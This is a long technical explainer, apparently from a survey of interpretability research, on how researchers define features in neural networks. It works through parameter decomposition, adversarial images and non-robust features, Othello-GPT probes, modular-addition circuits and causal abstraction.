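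They inserted an extra matrix into the middle of the pentagon network that passes its two inputs on unchanged. The right answer was therefore five subcomponents for W and two for the new matrix. The new method found these, although it had room for 20 in W alone, while the older method failed on this network. The new method also corrected the lengths, which came out at 0.993 of their true values.

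The two methods disagreed about the network with 100 functions. Both found 100 components in the matrix that feeds the neurons. In the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs onwards, the older method found 100 components, and the newer one found 50 subcomponents that seemed to act together as one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the older result came from a bad choice of how many components to keep on each input. They are probably right, since their result reproduces the network more closely. But their method also splits this matrix into about 100 pieces if the penalty on importance is too high. They could reject that setting because it made the reconstruction worse. Even though they had designed the task, they had not been sure beforehand which answer was correct.

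### From toy networks to a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes L3D, another way to find mechanisms in the weights, which reconstructs gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues ran the largest test of parameter decomposition so far in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

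When the researchers varied the number of subcomponents available from half the original number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, excluding those active less than once in a million tokens. Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, used almost all the latents they were given at every size. The stable count of subcomponents is better evidence about the network than a single short description would be, because it didn't depend on how many the researchers made available. It doesn't show that the subcomponents are the right ones, since a wrong decomposition could also have a stable size.

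The reconstruction was less impressive. Keeping only the subcomponents with any predicted importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The researchers also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of these subcomponents matter a great deal.

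Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve this, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable. Leaving out parts that matter only in extremely rare combinations makes a description much shorter and only slightly less accurate. This is a reasonable trade-off for someone who wants to understand the model. It also means the number of parts the model uses on an input depends on how much inaccuracy the researcher will accept.

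Measuring simplicity also involves choices. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure might rate a computation as more complicated when it is spread over several layers than when the same computation is done in one. In the language model, low rank wasn't enough, because some rank-one subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. The researchers added a penalty on how often each subcomponent is used, but they say they aren't confident that it is the best choice. Describing the weights therefore brings the description closer to the computation, but the description still depends on a coding language.

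### Blue eggs and red cubes

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that researchers shouldn't always look for a single correct level of description. Its example is a hypothetical network that sorts pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes into four classes. A researcher has examined the network on twenty pictures. One layer represents the object's colour and its shape, and the next layer uses both to choose the class.

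The researcher could say that the layer has two features (colour and shape), four (one for each kind of object) or twenty (one for each picture). The post treats these as points on a spectrum that runs from computational primitives, the basic variables of the network's own algorithm, through groups of inputs that the network treats alike, to memorised data points. An SAE might learn two features, then four, then twenty as it gets wider. Other properties that the layer represents, such as whether the object is furry or slightly translucent, might also lead it to learn four features rather than two.

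A description in the middle of the spectrum can help a researcher test the network's reliability. If the network behaves differently for each of the four kinds of object but consistently within each kind, the researcher can check four cases instead of every possible picture. Even memorised points can be the right level of detail, since a language model may have memorised celebrities' birthdays, which can't be worked out from a rule. The post advises asking which components would appear in a description of the computation that is compact and suits the researcher's purpose.

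This seems right as advice about explanation, but it makes what counts as a feature depend partly on the person explaining. The post concedes that an algorithm built from the wrong primitives will probably generalise differently from the network, which is a reason to prefer some descriptions to others even when they all fit the twenty pictures.

### When length is evidence

In the first calculation about coloured shapes, someone who had collected 3,000 items would conclude that the layer has six features, and someone who had collected 4,000 would conclude that it has nine. With 4 bits per coordinate instead of 8, the conclusion would change from six to nine at about 1,630 items. The network is the same in every case, so a difference in length that depends on these choices gives us information only about the describer.

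A shorter description is better evidence if it stays shorter under other reasonable codes and also works on data that played no part in choosing it. Suppose a researcher builds both dictionaries without any red triangles and then shows the network one. The six-direction dictionary predicts its activation vector, because it already contains red and triangle. The other dictionary has only eight entries and needs a new one, which takes another 800 bits. If the prediction is correct, the layer combines colours and shapes by addition, at least for that item. Whether the rest of the network reads colour and shape separately depends on its weights, and finding out requires changing them or intervening on the later layers.

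## Adversarial images and Othello: a property of the input or a variable in the network

"Feature" can mean a property of the input or something that a particular network represents. The redness of a triangle in a picture is a feature in the first sense, whether or not any network represents it. Two lines of research illustrate the difference. Research on adversarial images uses a definition of "feature" that doesn't mention networks. In research on a network that learned the board game Othello, the question is which of two equally true descriptions of the board the network relies on.

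### Any function of the input

An adversarial image is an ordinary photograph whose pixels someone has changed very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. For example, people still see a dog, but the network classifies the image as a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the changes affect patterns that people can't see but that help predict the class. Many researchers had regarded such errors as accidents, caused by the large number of pixels or by chance patterns in the training data.

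They defined a feature as any function that assigns a number to each input, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over the data, so a useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is γ-robustly useful if

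E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ ranges over the small changes an adversary may make to the image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but doesn't meet the second for any γ ≥ 0.

Suppose that dogs are labelled +1 and cats −1, that the two are equally common, and that two features each take the value +1 or −1. The first, based on ear shape, matches the label for 90 per cent of each animal's photographs. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its robust usefulness is also 0.8 if no permitted change alters the ears' shape. The second, based on a faint texture, matches the label for 95 per cent, so its usefulness is 0.9. But if an adversary can reverse its sign in any photograph, its robust usefulness is −1. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so it favours the texture.

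### Dogs with the label "cat"

If non-robust features exist, a network should be able to learn from them alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each photograph in a training set and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the photograph to that class. They then relabelled each photograph with its target class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, since a photograph of an apparently normal dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

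In one version they chose the target class at random, so what people could see in a photograph had almost no connection with its label. In the other, each class had a fixed substitute, so that all dogs might become cats. A network that learned only from visible properties would then misclassify nearly every ordinary photograph. These were the percentages of ordinary photographs that the networks classified correctly:

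| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered towards a fixed substitute | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The altered sets were clearly worse for training than the originals, but these results are hard to explain unless the alterations contained information about real cats.

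The alterations may also have added faint traces of visible properties, such as a hint of whiskers. Gabriel Goh of OpenAI looked for such traces in the version with random targets and concluded in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that they could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88 per cent. This is less of a concern for the version with fixed substitutes, in which the visible properties mostly point to the wrong class.

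*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a more dramatic version, in which the researchers removed every photograph of a cat from the training set. They kept photographs of something else that they had altered towards "cat", and the network learned to recognise ordinary cats without training on any. It tended to classify ordinary frogs as trucks, because the researchers had altered the frogs in the training set towards "truck" and labelled them as trucks. So the network had learned from the visible frogs as well as from the alterations.

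More recent studies have found non-robust features in other settings. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) argues that they can mislead ordinary networks even on unaltered photographs. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) reports an exception.

The most direct challenge came from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used the altered images to train networks without labels, for example by having them fill in hidden parts of an image. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort images using what each network had learned, compared with a network trained the same way on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, images restricted to robust features gave at least 79 per cent of the normal accuracy under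 all four training methods, including ordinary training with labels. With non-robust features, the worst result was 31 per cent. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and aren't truly useful.

This conclusion depends on a stricter definition of "useful". The 2019 formula refers only to images and labels, so a pattern's usefulness can't change with the training method. The training method changed whether the networks learned the pattern. The correlations that helped networks classify ordinary photographs in 2019 still exist, even if networks that fill in missing parts of images mostly ignore them.

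Some adversarial images may depend on the network rather than the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which new networks couldn't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such images "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Superposition is another explanation of this kind. If a network's feature directions overlap, an adversary can combine many small changes that have nothing to do with cats but each slightly increase the network's measurement of "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy networks and an image classifier, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds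 that an adversary can increase the interference by activating combinations of features that never occur naturally.

Both explanations could be right about different images, or about different parts of the same alteration. Interference alone doesn't easily explain why networks trained on mislabelled images of dogs could recognise ordinary cats. But that experiment doesn't show that every adversarial change contains a useful pattern.

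### What the definition lets in

The 2019 definition is operational, because anyone with a function, a set of labelled images and a list of permitted changes to them can calculate how useful and robust the function is. It isn't circular, because the labels come from people who classified the photographs, not from a list of features. It also allows for patterns that nobody can name, and excluding these was the main problem with defining features by human concepts.

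This definition counts every function as a feature, including mixtures such as "cat plus car". Elhage and colleagues rejected it because they wanted a word for the basic abstractions that seem to form reliably across networks.

Requiring features to be useful doesn't solve the problem, because usefulness depends on the labels and not on whether a function is a mixture. Suppose that a quarter of the photographs show a cat, a quarter show a car, and the rest show neither. If the task is to pick out photographs with a cat or a car, "cat" has a usefulness of 0.58, "cat plus car" has a usefulness of 1, the maximum, and "cat minus car" has a usefulness of 0. If the task is instead to tell the cats from the cars, "cat minus car" has a usefulness of 1, and "cat plus car" is useless because it is the same for every photograph of a cat or a car.

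Ilyas and colleagues noticed a similar problem with their own definition, and credit the point to Goh. One can add a useful, robust feature to a useless one that small changes easily disturb. The sum is useful because of the first part and non-robust because of the second, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature, though it isn't the kind they had in mind. They argue that such sums can't explain their experiment's results, because a network trained on images altered only in the useless part would have learned nothing about real cats. They conclude that their findings support a stronger claim than their definition can express.

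"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" aims to show that images contain predictive patterns that people can't see. Its broad definition of a feature does little harm to that argument, which doesn't depend on whether each pattern is basic or a mixture. The breadth is a bigger problem for someone who wants to list what a network represents, because the definition admits infinitely many functions, and they are the same for every network that receives the same kind of image.

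In their experiments, Ilyas and colleagues did need to know which features a given network uses, and they took these to be the activations in its second-to-last layer. The 2024 paper on one-class classification defines features as these activations, while Li and Wang's group defines a feature as a filter that turns one image into another, such as one that keeps only the edges. So researchers who disagree about whether non-robust features are useful don't all mean the same thing by "feature".

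### A network that sees only moves

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. The players take turns placing discs, one playing black and the other white. When a new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, the player flips the trapped discs to that colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves, each written as the name of a square, such as E3. The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the colour of any disc. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without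 the games that began with it. On games with that opening, the copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The state of the board is a property of the input, because anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the moves. To find out whether the model represented it, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are classifiers that take an activation vector and predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the vector's coordinates. The linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time in every layer. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time in the best layer, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained model. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but in a form that appeared nonlinear "in an essential way".

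### Black or mine

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the question. They trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probes had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Probe | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
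| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, opponent's or empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

Even the 75 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because both descriptions agree about which squares are empty. A probe that couldn't tell the colours apart would still get many squares right. Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game was right 61.8 per cent of the time.

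The two descriptions contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. To see how only one of them can be linear, suppose that the model represents the owner of a disc along one direction and whose turn it is along another. Let the first coordinate be +1 for my disc and −1 for the opponent's, where "I" am the player about to move. Let the second be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. An occupied square then has four possibilities:

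| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| My disc | (1, 1), black | (1, −1), white |
| Opponent's disc | (−1, 1), white | (−1, −1), black |

These points are the corners of a square. A straight line can separate my discs from the opponent's, but not black discs from white ones, because the two black points are at diagonally opposite corners. The colour depends on the product of the coordinates, which a nonlinear probe can calculate but a weighted sum can't. A linear probe for colour trained only on positions with black to move would presumably work well, because in those positions "black" and "mine" are the same.

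*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that "mine" suits the task better because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, regardless of colour. A model that represents discs this way can use the same weights for both players. Nanda's group also found parts of the model that attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's.

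Lee and colleagues cite this case to show that the choice of feature can decide whether a representation looks linear. Othello-GPT represents the board linearly under one description and nonlinearly under another. The data behind the earlier conclusion were sound, but the researchers had looked for black and white because people see those colours on the board.

Nanda and colleagues compare this to a model of physics with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". That seems too pessimistic for Othello, because the parts of the model that attend to alternate moves favour "mine" regardless of what people find natural.

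The probes find a separate direction for each state of each square, but *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and their states are distinct concepts. The model might therefore combine a representation of the square with one of its state, as a network could combine colour and shape. A linear probe can succeed in either case, so its success doesn't settle whether "my disc on C4" is a basic feature or a combination of "my disc" and "C4".

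### Present, decodable and used

The Othello research involves three different claims about a property:

- It is present, meaning that it holds of the input.
- It is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activation vectors.
- It is used, meaning that the network's output depends on its representation of the property.

The second claim, unlike the first, requires a network, but a weak form of it holds almost automatically. As long as an activation vector preserves the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could compute the board by applying the rules of Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the nonlinear probes. Anyone who claims that something is decodable should therefore specify what kind of probe can decode it, and how well the same kind of probe does without the trained network.

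Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to make such comparisons. The floor is the score that one could achieve from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The informative quantity is

share recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's examples is a set of small models that learned to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share recovered was 78 per cent before the change and 82 per cent after it, so the score fell because the data had become less informative, not because the model's representation had got worse. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of language models, including the work on Othello, and found that the input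 text largely explains some of their claims but not others.

A network might not use what a probe finds, however high the probe's score. Li and colleagues therefore intervened on Othello-GPT. They adjusted the activation vectors until the nonlinear probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, then let the model continue. Changing a single layer wasn't enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour, presumably because the model still had access to the real moves. So they repeated the adjustment in every later layer.

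They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they didn't change the activations. In another 1,000 positions, where the altered board could never occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more convincing, because the model can't have learned which moves usually follow a position that never occurs.

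Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding the direction for "mine" or "opponent's" to the activation vectors. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the direction for "empty" made the model treat an occupied square as free, with 0.02 errors.

These experiments show that the model uses its representation of the board, but most of them don't show whether it uses "black" or "mine", because in any one position, changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner. Better evidence comes from adding the same "mine" direction on both players' turns. This makes a disc black when it's black's turn and white when it's white's turn, so the direction can't stand for a colour.

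The model doesn't always rely on the complete board. Nanda's group found that, late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. They suggest that the model can sometimes use a simpler method, since few squares are empty by then and most of these are legal moves. But changing the model's representation of the board in late positions still changed its predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. So the model seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and the claim that the network uses a property can be true of a position without describing everything the network does there.

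The results extend beyond one small model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They report recovering the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features of it.

Ilyas and colleagues changed images and training data to show that networks use non-robust features, without first finding those features inside a network. This is good evidence that something in the images affects the output, but it doesn't identify the internal state responsible. The Othello researchers, by contrast, could change one disc in the model's representation while the list of moves stayed the same. A later section discusses more exactly what it means for a network to use a variable.

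### A word the model has not yet written

Both cases so far concern properties of the input, but some of a language model's internal states concern what it is about to write. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can represent a candidate for the last word of the second line before it starts that line. Changing this state changed the line that Claude wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the general pattern as representing a goal state ahead of time and using it to shape the text leading up to it.

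Suppose the first line ends with "light" and the model plans to rhyme it with "night". The word "night" isn't in the input, and the input doesn't make it the correct choice, since "bright" and "sight" also rhyme. Another model could plan a different word from the same line. In Othello, by contrast, the moves determine the board, whatever any model predicts.

One could still call the planned word a feature in the 2019 sense. If the model chooses words without randomness, its internal states are functions of its input, so there is a function that gives 1 for every first line after which this model plans "night" and 0 for every other. But that function describes a line only by what this one network will do with it, so nobody could evaluate it without running the model or knowing how it works.

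Definitions that limit features to properties of the input, such as the one about neurons in larger networks, therefore have to exclude planned words or stretch "property of the input" to include them. The definition from Barez and colleagues handles planned words better because it covers a concept's expression in the output as well as its presence in the input. Researchers also need a different test of whether they have labelled the internal state for a planned word correctly. Instead of looking for "night" in the first line, they can check whether the model goes on to write it, and whether replacing the planned word with "bright" changes the words leading up to the rhyme.

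## Modular addition: a feature as a unit of the network's computation

A planned word has more to do with the network's output than its input, and other internal states may have to do with neither. A definition based on computation covers all of these by treating a feature as a variable of the algorithm that the network runs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) suggests calling the relevant variables in a model's computation its features, and compares them to subatomic particles. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation, but they have to infer the variables.

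Software engineers have a similar problem when they try to recover a program's original variables from its machine instructions alone. But a neural network's computation was never written as source code, so there may be no single right answer. Modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, is one of the few cases that researchers have worked out in detail.

### Adding by angles

Eight hours after 7 o'clock, it is 3 o'clock. You can work this out by turning the numbers into angles. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock.

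A network can represent a number as a point on a circle, using two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Two identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 7 and 8, the cosine is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer they had trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

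The network arranges the numbers around five circles. On one of them, each step from a number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn, and on the others it covers 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113. Nanda and colleagues call 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 the key frequencies. For each of them, the network combines the points for the inputs a and b into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), where w is the size of the step. The last set of weights then gives each possible answer c the score

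cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score for an answer c is 1, its maximum, if c is correct. A single circle doesn't separate the answers well. On the circle with steps of 14/113 of a turn, an answer that is wrong by 8 lies only 1/113 of a turn from the right one, so it scores 0.998. But it scores much lower on some of the other circles. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 totals 1.4.

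Patterns at these frequencies appeared throughout the network, but they could have been by-products of some other method. The researchers therefore removed parts of the computation. Removing any key frequency from the output scores made the loss much worse, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The researchers found ten directions in the activations of the layer's 512 neurons, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each key frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing only these raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

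The representations of the input numbers also contain a sixth frequency, which later parts of the network hardly use. This frequency contributes features if any direction counts as a feature, but not if features are variables of the algorithm.

A network can also have such variables before its performance on new inputs improves. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, this network memorised sums. Over the next 8,000, removing the key frequencies damaged its answers to the training sums more and more, which means it was increasingly relying on them. It still failed on new sums during this period. After that, it lost what it had memorised and began to answer new sums correctly.

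### Clocks and pizzas

The identities require multiplication, but the neurons in this network only add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues tried every possible pair of inputs and confirmed that the layer's activations contained the right combinations of sines and cosines. They didn't explain how the neurons produced these combinations.

One of the researchers later guessed that the neurons used another identity, xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. A square depends on only one quantity, so a few neurons can approximate its curve with straight pieces.

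*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a different algorithm in small networks trained to add modulo 59. In some of these networks, the researchers fixed the attention so that both inputs always had the same weight. These networks still arranged the numbers in circles, but they averaged the two inputs' points instead of adding their angles.

On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. For any answer, the midpoints of all the pairs that produce it fall on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, since 225° and 45° become 450° and 90°, which are both 3 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza algorithm.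 It requires only absolute values, which the network's neurons can compute easily, whereas the clock algorithm requires multiplication, which ordinary attention can help to provide.

The pizza algorithm fails for points on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. If a network uses this algorithm, its score for the right answer should therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network with fixed attention but not in an ordinary one. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the formula for the pizza algorithm explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network compensates for the failure on opposite points by using several circles,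 because inputs that are opposite on one may be close together on another. Its accuracy was 33 per cent with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm, and others used no circles at all. Clock and pizza networks both use circles but compute different variables from them. A clock network computes the position of the sum, while a pizza network computes a midpoint, whose distance from the centre depends on the difference between the inputs. Someone who looked only for circles would miss this difference and find the same features in both networks.

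### Rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons of a pizza network double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a particular direction, and these directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The angle that describes a neuron's effect on the output is almost exactly twice the angle that describes its response. As a result, adding up the neurons' contributions approximates this integral:

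∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

The integral runs over a full circle of values of φ, the angle that differs from neuron to neuron. Its value is largest when t, the angle of a possible answer, is twice s, the angle of the midpoint. The integral is the area under a curve, and the network approximates it with one rectangle per neuron. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent on average. They found the same pattern in most of the 150 other networks they trained.

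They judge how well someone understands the layer by how much computation it takes to check a claim about its behaviour. Trying every input takes on the order of 228 million operations, and they think an account that relies on this provides no understanding of how the layer works. Using the integral, they could bound the error in roughly 69,000 operations, about as many as the layer has weights. The bound is loose, allowing errors of 48 to 70 per cent, and they attribute this to gaps in their understanding of the approximation.

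These results are for networks with fixed attention, so they don't establish how the neurons work in the original 2023 network. They also complicate the distinction between the two algorithms. The clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the network's scores as a whole, while the pizza formula explained 86 per cent. The clock formula fits better because the neurons also carry weaker signals at twice their main frequencies, which compensate for the pizza algorithm's failures on opposite points. A researcher who looked only at the scores could easily have concluded that the network was running the clock algorithm.

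### Choosing an algorithm and a level of detail

The 2023 network could have one variable between input and output (the sum modulo 113), five (an angle for each key frequency), ten (the cosines and sines of those angles) or 512 (the activations of the neurons), depending on how they are counted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm and representations it uses, and its physical implementation. They place explanations of a network's internal steps at the level of the algorithm. But the angles, the cosines and even the rectangles could all be part of a description at that level.

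All four counts can belong to true descriptions. An explanation of how the neurons double an angle, for example, doesn't contradict the claim that they double it. But the descriptions differ in what they predict about interventions. A description whose only variable is the sum doesn't predict what will happen when someone removes frequency 14, while a description with five angles predicts that the scores will then separate right answers from wrong ones less clearly.

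The choice of algorithm can even determine whether a network appears to have simple variables. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Earlier studies of networks that multiply analysed the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition. They found waves of nearly every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition.

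Ordering the numbers by exponent turns modular multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Dividing 3⁵ by 7 leaves 5, and dividing 3³ by 7 leaves 6. To multiply 5 by 6, one adds the exponents to get 8, subtracts 6 because the powers repeat every six steps, and gets 3² = 9, which leaves 2. Multiplying directly gives 30, which also leaves 2. The network multiplied in this way, by adding exponents on a clock. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the network's representation of them needed only a few frequencies, and its neurons fell into clear groups.

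So a claim that a quantity is a basic unit of a network's computation is incomplete unless it specifies an algorithm and a level of detail. Researchers then need a way to check that the network runs that algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation's intermediate steps, not just its outputs, to match what happens in the network's layers. To apply this standard, researchers have to specify which activations correspond to which step.

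### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction uses interventions to make this correspondence precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the relation between the objects is the same in both pairs. The correct answer is "yes" for two squares followed by two circles, because the objects in each pair match. It is also "yes" for a square and a star followed by a circle and a triangle, because neither pair contains matching objects. For two squares followed by a circle and a triangle, it is "no".

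A natural algorithm computes two variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and answers "yes" if they have the same value. In a simplified version of the example, a network receives four inputs that are each 0 or 1, and its first layer has four neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), n₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), n₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The rest of the network compares n₁ + n₂ with n₃ + n₄ and answers "yes" if they are equal. A researcher can test whether this network implements the algorithm as follows:

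1. Choose a high-level variable, such as "the first pair matches".
2. Propose a map from activations to the variable's values. Here the variable is true if n₁ and n₂ are equal, and false otherwise.
3. Carry out an interchange intervention. Run the network on one input, but replace the activations that the map uses with their values for another input. The network should give the answer that the algorithm gives when the variable alone takes its value from the other input.

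| | n₁, n₂ | n₃, n₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes |
| Input B (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| Input A, with n₁ and n₂ from input B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no |

Both inputs get "yes" on their own, but the mixture gets "no". The algorithm also gives "no", because "the first pair matches" is now false while "the second pair matches" is still true. If n₁ and n₂ had carried only the final answer, the swap would have changed nothing. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The vehicle of the variable is the pair of neurons, since n₁ alone is 0 for input B as well as for matching pairs. Feucht's group intervened on Llama in a similar way when it copied a sum from an addition problem into a question about months.

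In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own dedicated neurons. In an earlier study of this task, Geiger's group couldn't match the variables to sets of neurons, but could match them after rotating the layer's coordinates. Researchers therefore allow the map to use new coordinates for a layer. They convert the activations to these coordinates, swap the values of some of them, and convert the result back into activations.

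This makes the computational definition testable. Once a researcher has specified the algorithm and the kind of map allowed, anyone can measure the accuracy without first listing the features. The definition also predicts the results of untried swaps.

### When any network can run any algorithm

The theory doesn't limit the redescription to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. Roughly, the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some activations. The map can then perform the algorithm's computation itself by recovering the input from the activations, calculating what the variable should be, and translating a swap into activations that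 produce the required answer.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". With flexible enough maps, models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. The researchers also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. If all maps are allowed, every network has whatever features an algorithm requires, so we learn nothing about a network from the claim that it has a feature.

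Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, avoids this result. But it also excludes variables that a network represents nonlinearly, such as the onion-like layers in some recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

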